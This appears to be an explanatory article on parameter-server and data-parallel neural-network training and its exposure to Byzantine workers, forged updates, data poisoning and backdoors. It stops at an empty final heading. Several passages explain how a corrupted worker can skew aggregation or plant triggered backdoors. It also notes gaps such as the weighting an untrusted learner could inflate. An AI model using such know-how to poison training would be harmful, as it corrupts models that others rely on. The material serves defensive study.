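# Parameter-server training with many workers and random data shards, and its exposure to poisoned updates

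## Training one network on many machines

Parameter-server training uses many computers to train a single neural network. One machine or group of machines, the parameter server, holds the network's current parameters. The other machines are workers. Each worker takes a copy of the network, uses its own portion of the training data to compute an update to the parameters, and sends the update to the server. The server combines the updates, changes the parameters and sends out the result. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. A company can use this method to train on more data than one machine could process, and hospitals can use it to train a joint model without pooling their patients' records. Because every worker influences the final model, a worker that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can damage it.

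### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a long list of d adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small. The loss is a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the correct ones and close to zero when they match.

The gradient is a vector, or list, of d numbers. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases. A short enough step against the gradient lowers the loss.

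A model with one parameter, w, is enough to show the arithmetic. It predicts y as w times x, and its only training example is x = 2, y = 6. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The gradient of (2w − 6)² is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The learning rate, a number the engineer picks, sets the length of the step. With a rate of 0.05, the new value of w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, so the model predicts 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w ever closer to 3.

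Real training sets contain millions of examples, each with its own gradient. If a second example has x = 1 and y = 2, its gradient at w = 1 is −2, and the gradient of the average loss over both examples is −9, which differs from the gradient of either one. Averaging over millions of examples before every step would take far too long, so practitioners draw a few at random and use their average gradient as an estimate. This is stochastic gradient descent, and the set of examples behind one step is a minibatch. If every example has the same chance of selection, the estimate is right on average, though any single estimate will be off. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that averaging over a minibatch divides the typical deviation by the square root of the minibatch's size, so a hundred examples cut it to a tenth.

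### Dividing the work

The gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients, so the work is easy to divide. Suppose one machine computes the gradient for the first example and another for the second, both at w = 1. They return −16 and −2. A third machine averages the two, gets −9, and moves w to 1.45, the same step one computer would have taken with both examples.

This arrangement is data parallelism: every worker has the whole network and a different part of the training data, its shard. Model parallelism instead splits the network itself, so that each machine stores and computes only some of the parameters. Engineers need it when a network is too large for one machine, and the machines then exchange intermediate results of a shared calculation. (Engineers also use "shard" for a slice of the parameters, which is a different thing.)

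One cycle of data-parallel training is a round. With n workers it goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters, θ, to the workers.
2. Each worker draws a minibatch from its shard and computes the gradient of the loss at θ.
3. Each worker sends the resulting vector, its update, to the server.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function F that turns the n updates into one vector. The usual rule is the plain average.
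5. The server takes a step: the new parameters are θ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the learning rate and g₁ to gₙ are the updates.

In many systems, the worker takes several training steps before sending an update to the server. This update, called a pseudo-gradient, is the difference between the parameters the worker received and those it ended with. The machines communicate less often, and the server's part of the round stays the same.

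*Parameter Servers*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, traces the core idea to work by Smola and Narayanamurthy in 2010 on statistical models with hidden variables. Google's DistBelief system applied it to deep networks in 2012. Central servers have since become less common inside data centres. Wan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training*, describe how clusters of identical, closely linked processors led engineers to collective communication, in which the machines sum their gradients among themselves. They also argue for a partial return to parameter servers, because collective communication makes fast machines wait for slow ones at every layer of the network when language models train on texts of very different lengths. In their tests, a design closer to a parameter server made training up to 36% faster. Both designs combine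 vectors supplied by other machines, so the choice between them matters less for security than it might seem.

### Vectors of unknown origin

An update is a list of d numbers. It contains no record of which data the worker used, or whether the worker used any. In the two-machine example, the server received −16 and −2, which are both correct even though one is eight times the other. If the second machine had skipped its example and sent −2 anyway, the server would have received the same message.

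The server could in principle check the workers' updates. Blanchard and colleagues consider the classical remedy, in which the machines agree on a sample of data and all repeat the calculation. They reject it because moving the data and redoing the work defeats the purpose of distributing the work. If the data are private, the server can't repeat the calculation because it doesn't have the data.

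A corrupted worker is one that departs from the protocol or trains on tampered data. The cause may be an attacker, a hardware fault, or a stalled process. Analyses usually assume that at most f of the n workers are corrupted and that the server has no list of them.

The worst case is called Byzantine, after the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan. Some are traitors, who may do anything, including telling different things to different colleagues. The paper proves that when senders have full control over what their messages contain, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Lamport later explained that he presented the problem as a story to draw attention to it.

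Distributed machine learning can also have traitors, but it avoids much of the difficulty of the original Byzantine generals problem. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server that receives every message and makes the decision, so a traitor gains nothing by sending different messages to different machines. The server must still combine reports when some are false. For a choice between attack and retreat, Lamport and colleagues suggested a majority vote, and they noted that a few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. Updates seldom produce a majority, because two uncorrupted workers with different minibatches will almost never send the same vector.

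In this setting, a Byzantine failure means that a corrupted worker may send any vector. The model of Blanchard and colleagues also lets corrupted workers coordinate and gives them full knowledge of the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates. Few real attackers would know so much, but a defence that withstands such workers also withstands every milder failure, including a broken memory chip. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier result that no method can give a general guarantee once half the workers are corrupted. Intuitively, if two groups of equal size send contradictory updates, the server has no basis for choosing between them.

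Boudou and colleagues compare Byzantine failures with a weaker threat, data poisoning, in which a worker follows the prescribed algorithm but someone has tampered with its shard before training began. Its update is a gradient computed correctly from bad data, whereas a forged update is a vector that a corrupted worker chose without computing it from data. "Poisoned update" covers any update that harms the model, however it arose.

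The one-parameter model shows how much more an attacker can change the update by forging it than by poisoning the data. Suppose a worker's example has x = 1 and y must lie between 0 and 10. At w = 1 the gradient is 2(1 − y), so whatever false value of y the attacker writes into the shard, the update stays between −18 and +2. A forged update could be a million, and if the server takes a plain average, that value determines the step.

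Attackers also differ in what they want the finished model to do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy from attacks with a narrower target. Broad damage usually shows up in routine accuracy measurements. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is a behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. BadNets (2017), which introduced the technique, added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

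An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data or a forged update. NIST reports that most backdoors planted through updates fade unless the compromised workers keep taking part regularly. It also considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Parameter-server training makes this easier, because anyone who controls a worker already has some of that control.

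### Who runs the workers

The risk from poisoned updates depends on how well the server's operator knows the machines that report to it. In recommendation systems, the server and its workers typically belong to the same company. In *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe ByteDance's parameter servers, which support recommendation, search and advertising in services such as TikTok. One training workload they measured used 346 workers and 124 servers, with each server holding part of the parameters.

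Many recommendation models combine data and model parallelism. Most of their parameters are in embedding tables, which store a learned vector for each item in a category, such as each user or product. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025) cites an advertising model with up to 3.2 trillion parameters, over 98% of them in such tables. As *NestPipe* (2026) explains, training systems often split the tables across the workers and give every worker a copy of the remaining layers. In such a system, a corrupted worker is more likely to be a failing machine than an attacker.

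Hospitals also know one another, but they cannot inspect each other's data. They use federated learning, which in its original form leaves the data with their owners and moves only updates. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, describe the usual round: the server sends out a model, each site trains it on local records and returns a weight update, and the server merges the updates. The largest medical example the paper lists, the tumour-segmentation project FeTS, trained across 71 sites on 6,314 cases. Most projects are far smaller, and only ten of the 107 health-care studies in a review the paper cites reported real deployment across clinical sites. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a project in which two clients, in Heidelberg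 and Utrecht, trained a model for planning children's radiotherapy. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the Heidelberg client exchanged model weights with the server through a cloud storage folder.

When the workers are phones, the operator deals with millions of privately owned devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. In the older system, each phone computed its own gradients. One Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million phones in all. For privacy, Google also used cryptographic methods that limited what the server could learn from any single phone's upload, which left even less to inspect.

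Google now has phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates. It trains the model in secure hardware that decrypts the data only for programs on a public list. So far, Google has trained models of up to ten million parameters this way. An attacker who controls a phone can no longer forge an update but can still upload false data.

Operators know least about their workers when training language models over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with participants whom nobody had approved in advance. Earlier runs such as INTELLECT-1 had admitted only approved participants.

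## What happens in one round of the parameter server

In 2014, Li, Andersen and colleagues described an open-source parameter server in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*. They tested it with 800 workers and 200 servers on a model that predicts ad clicks from 65 billion input features. Workers exchange data with the servers through two operations, pulling parameters and pushing updates.

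### The algorithm, with a small example

Li and colleagues explain their system with a simple method, distributed subgradient descent. The goal is to find parameters θ that minimise the sum of the loss ℓ(x, y, θ) over all training examples, plus a penalty Ω(θ) that discourages needlessly complicated models. The rounds follow the cycle in the previous section, but each worker uses its whole shard instead of a minibatch. Worker r loads its shard, Dᵣ, once at the start. In round t it pulls the current parameters, θ(t), and adds up the gradients for all the examples (x, y) in Dᵣ:

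gᵣ(t) = Σ ∂ℓ(x, y, θ(t)).

It pushes this sum to the servers, which compute

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ · (g₁(t) + … + gₙ(t) + ∂Ω(θ(t))).

The symbol ∂ stands for a subgradient, which is the gradient wherever one exists and a substitute for it at points where none does, such as θ = 0 for |θ|. The servers add the updates instead of averaging them, which has the same effect as averaging with a learning rate n times as large.

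Suppose three workers train a model that predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Each worker has one example, and the loss is the squared error with no penalty term. The gradient for an example is 2 · (prediction − y) · (x₁, x₂). Both parameters start at 1.

| Worker | (x₁, x₂) | Correct y | Prediction | Update pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (−4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | (−6, −6) |

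The updates add up to (−10, −8). With a learning rate of 0.1, θ₁ rises from 1 to 2 and θ₂ from 1 to 1.8. The total loss falls from 14 to 2.48, and further rounds move θ toward (3, 2), which fits all three examples exactly.

### A server made of many machines

A model with billions of parameters may not fit on one server, and a single server would have to handle every worker's traffic. Li and colleagues therefore divide the parameters among a group of servers. Each parameter has a key, the keys have a fixed order, and each server is responsible for one or more ranges of keys. In the small example, server A could hold θ₁ and server B could hold θ₂. Worker 1 would then communicate only with A, worker 2 only with B, and worker 3 with both.

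The system assigns the ranges of keys by consistent hashing. It arranges the keys around a ring and places each server on the ring with a hash function, which turns any identifier into a position that looks random. Each server manages the keys between its own position and the next server's. When a server joins or leaves, only the neighbouring ranges move to a different server. Each physical machine usually appears at several positions, so that if it fails, several other machines share its load.

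Two other machines coordinate the work. A server manager tracks which servers are running and which keys each one holds. A task scheduler assigns data to the workers, monitors their progress and reassigns unfinished tasks when a worker disappears. The workers never communicate with one another.

Li and colleagues made the system this complex because large machine-learning jobs often fail. Over three months in one cluster at a large internet company, they recorded failure rates of 7.8% for jobs that used about 100 machine-hours, 13.7% at about 1,000 and 24.7% at about 10,000. The last figure comes from only 77 jobs, compared with more than 13,000 for the first. Most of the failed jobs had lost machines or been preempted by other work, and had no way to recover.

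To survive the loss of a server, each server also stores copies of its neighbours' key ranges. A push is complete only once these copies have been updated too. The servers can add up the workers' updates first and copy only the result, which greatly reduces traffic when there are hundreds of workers. In one test, the system recovered from losing a server in 0.8 seconds.

Losing a worker matters less. Li and colleagues note that training can often continue without replacing it, because losing a small amount of data barely affects the model.

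These measures protect against machines that stop, but not against a worker that keeps running and sends a bad update. The servers add that update to the sum and copy the result like any other.

### How much of the model a worker needs

Worker 1's example has x₂ = 0, so θ₂ has no effect on its prediction and the second entry of its update is zero. Worker 1 therefore did not need to pull θ₂. The same holds on a large scale in advertising models, where a feature might be a particular phrase in an advertisement. A worker needs the parameter for that phrase only if the phrase occurs in its shard.

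Li and colleagues use the term "working set" for the parameters a worker needs. When they assigned their advertising data to workers at random, the average working set was 7.8% of the parameters with 100 workers and 0.15% with 10,000.

The saving also leaves the server with fewer updates to compare for each parameter, which is a drawback when workers may be corrupted. If each of 100 workers uses 7.8% of the parameters, the average parameter receives updates from about eight workers. With 10,000 workers, the average is still only about 15. Common features appear in almost every shard, which means many rare features must get updates from far fewer workers than average. A corrupted worker might be the only source of updates for a rare phrase, and the server would then have no other updates to compare with that worker's.

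When training a deep network, each worker needs all d parameters. In a typical layer, every parameter multiplies a value computed from the input, and this value is seldom zero for every example in a minibatch, so almost every parameter affects the loss. If the parameters don't fit on one machine, the worker has to be a group of machines that use model parallelism.

The embedding tables in recommendation models remain sparse. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tables in five families of Google's advertising models have up to 300 million rows. Each training example looks up between 1 and 230 values per feature.

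### From topic models to a general system

The first parameter server was built for topic models, which infer the subjects of documents from the words in them. The machines share a table that counts how often each word is assigned to each topic. In earlier systems, each machine processed its own block of documents and then waited for the slowest machine before they reconciled their copies of the table. The network sat idle until then.

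Smola and Narayanamurthy, working at Yahoo, removed the waiting in *An Architecture for Parallel Topic Models* (2010). They kept the shared table in memcached, an existing program that stores data across many machines. Each worker went through the vocabulary one word at a time. It added the change in its local count since the last synchronisation to the shared count, then copied the new shared count back. They suggested that the same scheme could synchronise parameters in stochastic gradient descent.

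Google's DistBelief did this for deep networks two years later. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes DistBelief's Downpour method, in which the parameter server applies each gradient as it arrives, without waiting for other workers. DistBelief trained a speech-recognition network of 42 million parameters to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single graphics processor (GPU) needed.

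Li and colleagues call the memcached design the first generation of parameter servers. They place DistBelief in the second generation, which was built for particular applications. They present their own system as a third, general-purpose generation that lets the engineer decide how long the machines should wait for one another.

### Waiting for slow workers

In synchronous operation, the servers wait for every worker's update before they change the parameters. All workers then start the next round from the same values, and the result matches what one machine would have computed. However, every machine has to wait for the slowest one.

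In asynchronous operation, a worker may start computing its next gradient without waiting for the latest parameters. Its update is then stale, because the gradient was computed at parameters the model no longer has. In the small example, suppose worker 3 starts a second round while it still has θ = (1, 1). It computes (−6, −6) again, although the correct gradient at the new parameters, (2, 1.8), is only (−2.4, −2.4).

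Dean and colleagues acknowledge that little theory justified this for deep networks, but they found it remarkably effective in practice. Part of the reason is Adagrad, a rule that gives each parameter its own learning rate. The rate is a constant divided by the square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients so far, so parameters with large or erratic gradients take smaller steps. If a forged update contains one enormous value, Adagrad moves the parameter by no more than the constant, but the value's square stays in the sum, so the parameter can hardly move afterwards.

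Bounded delay is a compromise between synchronous and asynchronous training. The engineer sets a maximum delay, τ, and a worker may start a round only when all work from more than τ rounds earlier has finished. With τ = 0 the system is synchronous, and with no limit it is fully asynchronous. Li and colleagues tested several values on their advertising model, training to the same quality each time. At τ = 0, workers were idle half the time. At τ = 16 they were idle only 1.7% of the time, but stale gradients slowed the model's progress, so the workers had to do more computing. The best balance between idle time and extra computing was at τ = 8.

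The choice between synchronous and asynchronous updates also affects what a defence can do. A synchronous server receives n updates computed at the same parameters, so it can compare them and look for outliers. A server that applies each gradient on arrival can compare it only with what it has stored about earlier ones, and an honest update may look unusual because it was computed at older parameters.

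### Training locally between messages

Workers can also communicate less often by sending pseudo-gradients that each cover several training steps. In federated averaging, the standard method of federated learning, the server averages the parameters that the workers end the round with.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea to language models. They wanted to train one model on several clusters of processors with slow connections between them. Each cluster acts as one worker. It starts from the shared parameters θ(t−1), takes H steps on its own shard and ends with parameters θᵣ(t). Its update is the pseudo-gradient

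Δᵣ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵣ(t).

The average of the n updates is Δ(t) = (1/n) · Σ Δᵣ(t). An outer optimiser then uses this average in place of a gradient. In the simplest case, the step is θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α · Δ(t), where α is the outer learning rate. With α = 1, the new parameters are the average of the workers' parameters.

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, a worker with the example x = 2, y = 6 starts at w = 1 and moves to 1.8 and then to 2.28, so its pseudo-gradient after two steps is 1 − 2.28 = −1.28. A worker with the example x = 1, y = 2 also starts at w = 1 and moves to 1.1 and then to 1.19, which gives −0.19. The average is −0.735, so a plain outer step with α = 1 brings w to 1.735, halfway between 2.28 and 1.19.

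If H is 1 and both optimisers take plain gradient steps, the method is ordinary data-parallel training. DiLoCo instead uses AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, inside each worker, and Nesterov momentum outside. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the outer step as

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α · (Δ(t) + β · m(t)).

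Here m is a running total of past updates, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast they fade. Momentum smooths training, but it also prolongs the effect of a poisoned update. One round's average eventually moves the parameters by a total of α/(1 − β) times its own size. For β = 0.9, that is ten times as far as a step without momentum.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers on a language model of 150 million parameters. The workers synchronised every 500 steps, so 64,000 steps of training required 128 rounds. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

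Sarfi and colleagues found a small drop in quality in a different setting, with a model of 512 million parameters and 15 local steps per round. DiLoCo's final loss was 2.76, against 2.69 for ordinary data-parallel training. Multiplying their message sizes by the number of synchronisations gives about 84 gigabytes of updates per worker for DiLoCo and 2.5 terabytes for the ordinary method. DiLoCo sends half as many bits per number, which accounts for a factor of two in that difference, and its less frequent communication accounts for the rest.

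Local training makes an update harder to check. The server could verify a gradient by repeating one calculation on one minibatch, but to verify a pseudo-gradient from DiLoCo, it would have to repeat 500 training steps in the same order, with the same data and optimiser state.

### Summing without a server

In all-reduce, the workers add up their updates among themselves, and each ends with the total. The usual version arranges the n workers in a ring. Each worker divides its update into n slices and passes one slice to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that slice and passes the sum on. After n − 1 such steps, each worker holds the complete sum for one slice. The workers then send the finished slices around the ring until everyone has all of them.

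With the three workers from the table, worker 1 might send its first entry, −4, to worker 2. Worker 2 adds 0 and passes −4 to worker 3, which adds −6 and holds the total, −10. The second entry starts at worker 2 as −2, becomes −8 at worker 3 and stays at −8 when worker 1 adds 0. Worker 3 receives only the sum of the first entries of workers 1 and 2, −4, not the separate values.

The table compares this with a parameter server, for n workers, S servers and updates of d numbers. The last row describes an all-gather, in which the workers pass complete updates around the ring without adding them together.

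| Design | Each worker sends | Each server sends | Who receives individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter server | d | nd/S | Each server receives its own slice of every update |
| Ring all-reduce | 2d(n − 1)/n | No server | Each worker receives one slice from one neighbour; everything else is a sum |
| All-gather of updates | (n − 1)d | No server | Every worker receives every update in full |

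A single server with 100 workers would have to send 100 times as much data as any one of them, which makes it a bottleneck. Adding more servers relieves the bottleneck. If every worker also acts as a server for a slice of the parameters, each machine sends the same amount of data as it would in a ring. Wan and colleagues use this arrangement in their design for language models and calculate that its total traffic is the same as a ring's.

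The route data takes still matters, because a ring can be laid out so that most messages stay between processors in the same machine, where links are fast. According to Wan and colleagues' formulas, 32 processors in groups of eight would send about six times as much data between machines under the server-like design as in a ring. The server-like design was much slower than the collective method in their tests of communication across machines, although processing long texts took long enough to hide the delay.

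The last column of the table matters most for poisoned updates. A ring produces only the sum of the updates, so a defence can't use it to compare workers. A parameter server receives separate updates, but each machine in the server group has only a slice of each one. A rule that handles each parameter separately, such as taking the median, can run on each machine alone. A rule that measures the distance between whole updates requires the machines to add up their partial results first.

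An all-gather sends every worker's update to all the others, so each worker can apply any aggregation rule, but the traffic grows with the number of workers. It is practical when updates are small. Sarfi and colleagues use it for SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only a few per cent of each update.

### Which design runs where

Parameter servers remain common in recommendation and advertising. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes the typical production system as a training cluster, a parameter server and a separate cluster that fetches the newest parameters from the server and answers users' requests. Copying all the parameters can take minutes, so real systems send only the changes. A poisoned update could reach users soon after it reaches the server.

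Google's advertising models use parameter servers for only part of their training. Kurian and colleagues explain that a new model first trains on months of past data, typically using 64 to 256 of Google's TPU processors, whose combined memory can hold the embedding tables. It then learns from new data as it arrives. One to four processors are fast enough for this but may have too little memory for the tables, which may therefore move to parameter servers on ordinary computers.

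Large language models are mostly trained with collective communication inside one data centre. Wan and colleagues call sharded data parallelism, which relies on this kind of communication, the standard choice for the later stages of training. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a similar setup for pre-training, the first stage, in which copies of the model average their gradients collectively and every copy must take part in every step. One failure can therefore halt the whole run.

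The team's alternative brings back the parameter server. Several groups of processors, called learners, train independently on their own shards. A central syncer, running on ordinary processors, collects pieces of their parameters, computes the pseudo-gradients and returns the result. It needs only a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then waits briefly for others if there is time.

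In a test with eight learners of unequal speed, waiting for all eight gave an average score of 54.4 on text benchmarks but left processors idle. Proceeding with whichever learner was ready lowered the score to 51.4, and adding the short wait raised it to 55.3 without leaving processors idle.

The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. The system with eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for conventional training that could scale down after failures and back up again. Both produced models of about the same quality. The failures were simulated and the models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results do not show that the design works for the largest models.

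The design assumes honest learners. The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and it relies on each learner to report its own amount. This is reasonable inside one company, but an untrusted learner could exaggerate the amount and gain influence without tampering with its parameters.

Other DiLoCo variants have no central server. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with approximate mixing among the workers, so one failed exchange does not have to delay all of them. The workers' copies of the model then differ slightly, and no single machine can collect and compare all the updates.

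## Random data shards and why honest updates resemble one another

A server that compares updates can spot a corrupted one only if the uncorrupted workers send similar vectors. Their similarity depends largely on how the workers get their training data. If the operator assigns the examples at random, every shard resembles the whole data set, so the workers all estimate the same gradient. If each worker brings its own data, honest updates can differ so much that a corrupted one does not stand out.

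### Ways to divide the data

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Shuffling*, describe the usual procedure. The operator shuffles the N training examples, cuts the list into n equal, non-overlapping shards, and gives one to each worker. Each worker then goes through its shard one minibatch at a time until all the data have been used once, which completes an epoch. Before the next epoch, the operator can shuffle the whole data set again and deal out new shards (global reshuffling), or each worker can reorder the shard it already has (local reshuffling), so that no data need to move between machines.

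Most theory assumes a simpler scheme, sampling with replacement, in which every draw picks each of the N examples with probability 1/N, regardless of earlier draws. Shuffling samples without replacement, so the second draw comes from the remaining N − 1 examples, the third from N − 2, and so on. The draws are therefore not independent, but this makes little difference to training. Meng and colleagues proved that for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, global shuffling converges about as fast as independent sampling if there are fewer epochs than training examples, as there are in almost every real training run. Yun, Rajput and Sra (2021), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD with Shuffling*, proved that shuffling is faster over many epochs for smooth losses whose gradient is small only near the minimum.

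In federated learning, the data stay with their owners, so the division is fixed before training starts.

A random split gives workers similar mixes of classes. Suppose a data set has 60,000 images, with 6,000 in each of ten classes, and the operator deals them at random to 50 workers, 1,200 to each. A worker gets an average of 120 images per class, with a standard deviation of √(1,200 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.98), or about 10. (The factor 0.98 accounts for the fact that no image can be dealt twice.) About 95% of the class counts will therefore lie between 100 and 140.

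Minibatches are less balanced than shards. If a worker draws 100 images from its shard, it gets about ten per class, with a standard deviation of 3. That deviation is 30% of the expected number, compared with 9% for the shard.

### Why honest gradients agree on average

Let ∇ℓⱼ(θ) be the gradient for example j. The full gradient is the average over all N examples:

∇L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ∇ℓⱼ(θ).

When every example has the same chance of selection, a minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇L(θ), meaning that its expected value is ∇L(θ). With random shards, the updates of all uncorrupted workers are unbiased estimates of this same vector.

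In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), each worker computes the gradient over its whole shard, and all shards are the same size. As in the earlier two-machine example, these gradients average to the full gradient however the operator divides the data. If the data is assigned at random, each worker's gradient is also close to the full gradient, which makes the updates comparable.

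This situation is usually called independent and identically distributed data, or IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it to mean that every minibatch a worker uses is statistically identical to a uniform random sample, with replacement, from all the workers' data combined. Blanchard and colleagues rely on a version of this assumption when they treat the honest updates in a round as independent random vectors with the same distribution, centred on the true gradient.

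Fixed shards satisfy the assumption only approximately. Once the operator has assigned the shards, a worker's minibatches give unbiased estimates of the gradient over its own shard, ∇Lᵣ(θ), which differs slightly from ∇L(θ). This difference persists across rounds until the next global reshuffle.

### How far apart honest updates are

It is easiest to begin with one parameter. Let σ² be the variance of its gradient across single examples. A minibatch gradient averages b of these values, so its deviation from the full gradient is

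(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_b) / b,

where each v is one example's deviation, with mean zero and variance σ². Squaring the sum gives b squared terms, which are each σ² on average, and many products of two different deviations. The products average to zero because the draws are independent. The variance of the minibatch gradient is therefore bσ²/b², or σ²/b. The average of n workers' updates covers nb examples, so its variance is σ²/(nb).

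For a whole update, the variances of all d parameters add up. If σ² now stands for the average variance per parameter, the expected squared distance between an honest update gᵣ and the full gradient is

E‖gᵣ − ∇L(θ)‖² = dσ²/b.

Two honest updates are further from each other than from the full gradient. The expected squared distance between them is 2dσ²/b.

The honest spread is the variation among the updates of uncorrupted workers in one round. If H is the set of uncorrupted workers, |H| is their number and ḡ is the average of their updates, the honest spread is

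(1/|H|) · Σ ‖gᵣ − ḡ‖², summed over the workers r in H.

With random shards, its expected value is slightly less than dσ²/b.

The three examples in the previous section's table had gradients (−4, 0), (0, −2) and (−6, −6). Suppose a large data set contains equally many copies of each example. The full gradient is then (−3.33, −2.67), with length 4.3. Each entry has a variance of 6.2, so dσ² is 12.4. A worker that draws a single example will typically be √12.4, or 3.5, away from the full gradient. With minibatches of 100, the typical distance falls to 0.35, and the average of 50 such workers is typically 0.05 away.

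Random shards contribute little to the spread among honest updates. In the example with 60,000 images, the gradient over a shard of 1,200 has a variance of about σ²/1,200 per parameter, compared with σ²/100 for a minibatch of 100. Lasting differences between shards therefore account for only about a twelfth of the spread, and the rest is new noise in every round.

### Measurements in real networks

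*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) tested the 1/b rule on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The researchers drew 200 random minibatches at each minibatch size b from 2 to 256, and estimated gradients from small differences in the loss instead of computing them directly. The variance of these estimates fell in proportion to 1/b, as expected. At minibatches of 128 to 256 examples, the noise was about as large as the typical gradient estimate.

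In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the gradient noise scale in more than 400 training runs. This quantity, dσ²/‖∇L(θ)‖² in the notation used here, is the minibatch size at which the noise in an update is as large as the full gradient. It reached about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, and hundreds of images for image generators.

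By these numbers, honest updates in language-model training can look very different from one another. Suppose eight workers split a minibatch of about a million tokens, so each gets 131,072, and the noise scale is one million. The expected squared distance between an update and the full gradient is 7.6 times the gradient's squared length, so a typical update is 2.8 gradient lengths away. The cosine similarity of two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, would be only about 0.12.

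Operators can measure the noise with almost no overhead. Aach and colleagues compared the squared length of one worker's gradient, which averages ‖∇L(θ)‖² + dσ²/b, with that of the combined gradient, which averages ‖∇L(θ)‖² + dσ²/(nb). These two equations can be solved for ‖∇L(θ)‖² and σ². A defender could use the same calculation to decide how much variation to expect, although corrupted workers could distort the result.

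The noise also changes over time and with the learning rate. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient variance grows as a language model's parameters move away from their starting values. The researchers moved the parameters in random directions instead of following a training run, so the growth in actual training could differ. Aach and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. A limit on distance that suits one stage of training or one learning rate may be wrong for another.

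An operator who watches only averages can miss differences between workers. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on eight processors and tracked how much the workers' losses, gradient lengths and gradient directions differed. When each worker used its own random seed instead of a shared one, losses and gradient lengths differed more, while the average loss still fell smoothly.

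### Updates after several local steps

Pseudo-gradients may agree more closely than gradients because a worker that takes H steps averages over H minibatches. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found this in its tests. Updates based on a single gradient varied widely in direction even with random shards, and many pairs had negative cosine similarity. After local training on random shards, the updates pointed in almost the same direction.

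Douillard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with DiLoCo. When they compared 250, 500 and 1,000 local steps, more steps made the workers' pseudo-gradients more similar. With random shards, the similarity was also nearly the same for every pair of workers.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports results that are less encouraging for a defender. The cosine similarity between workers' pseudo-gradients began at about 0.1, stayed near zero for much of training and ended at about −0.1. Honest workers that train language models may therefore send nearly perpendicular updates. Larger models had lower similarity. The paper's main experiments used 30 or 100 local steps, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier DiLoCo results.

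### What a defender gains from random shards

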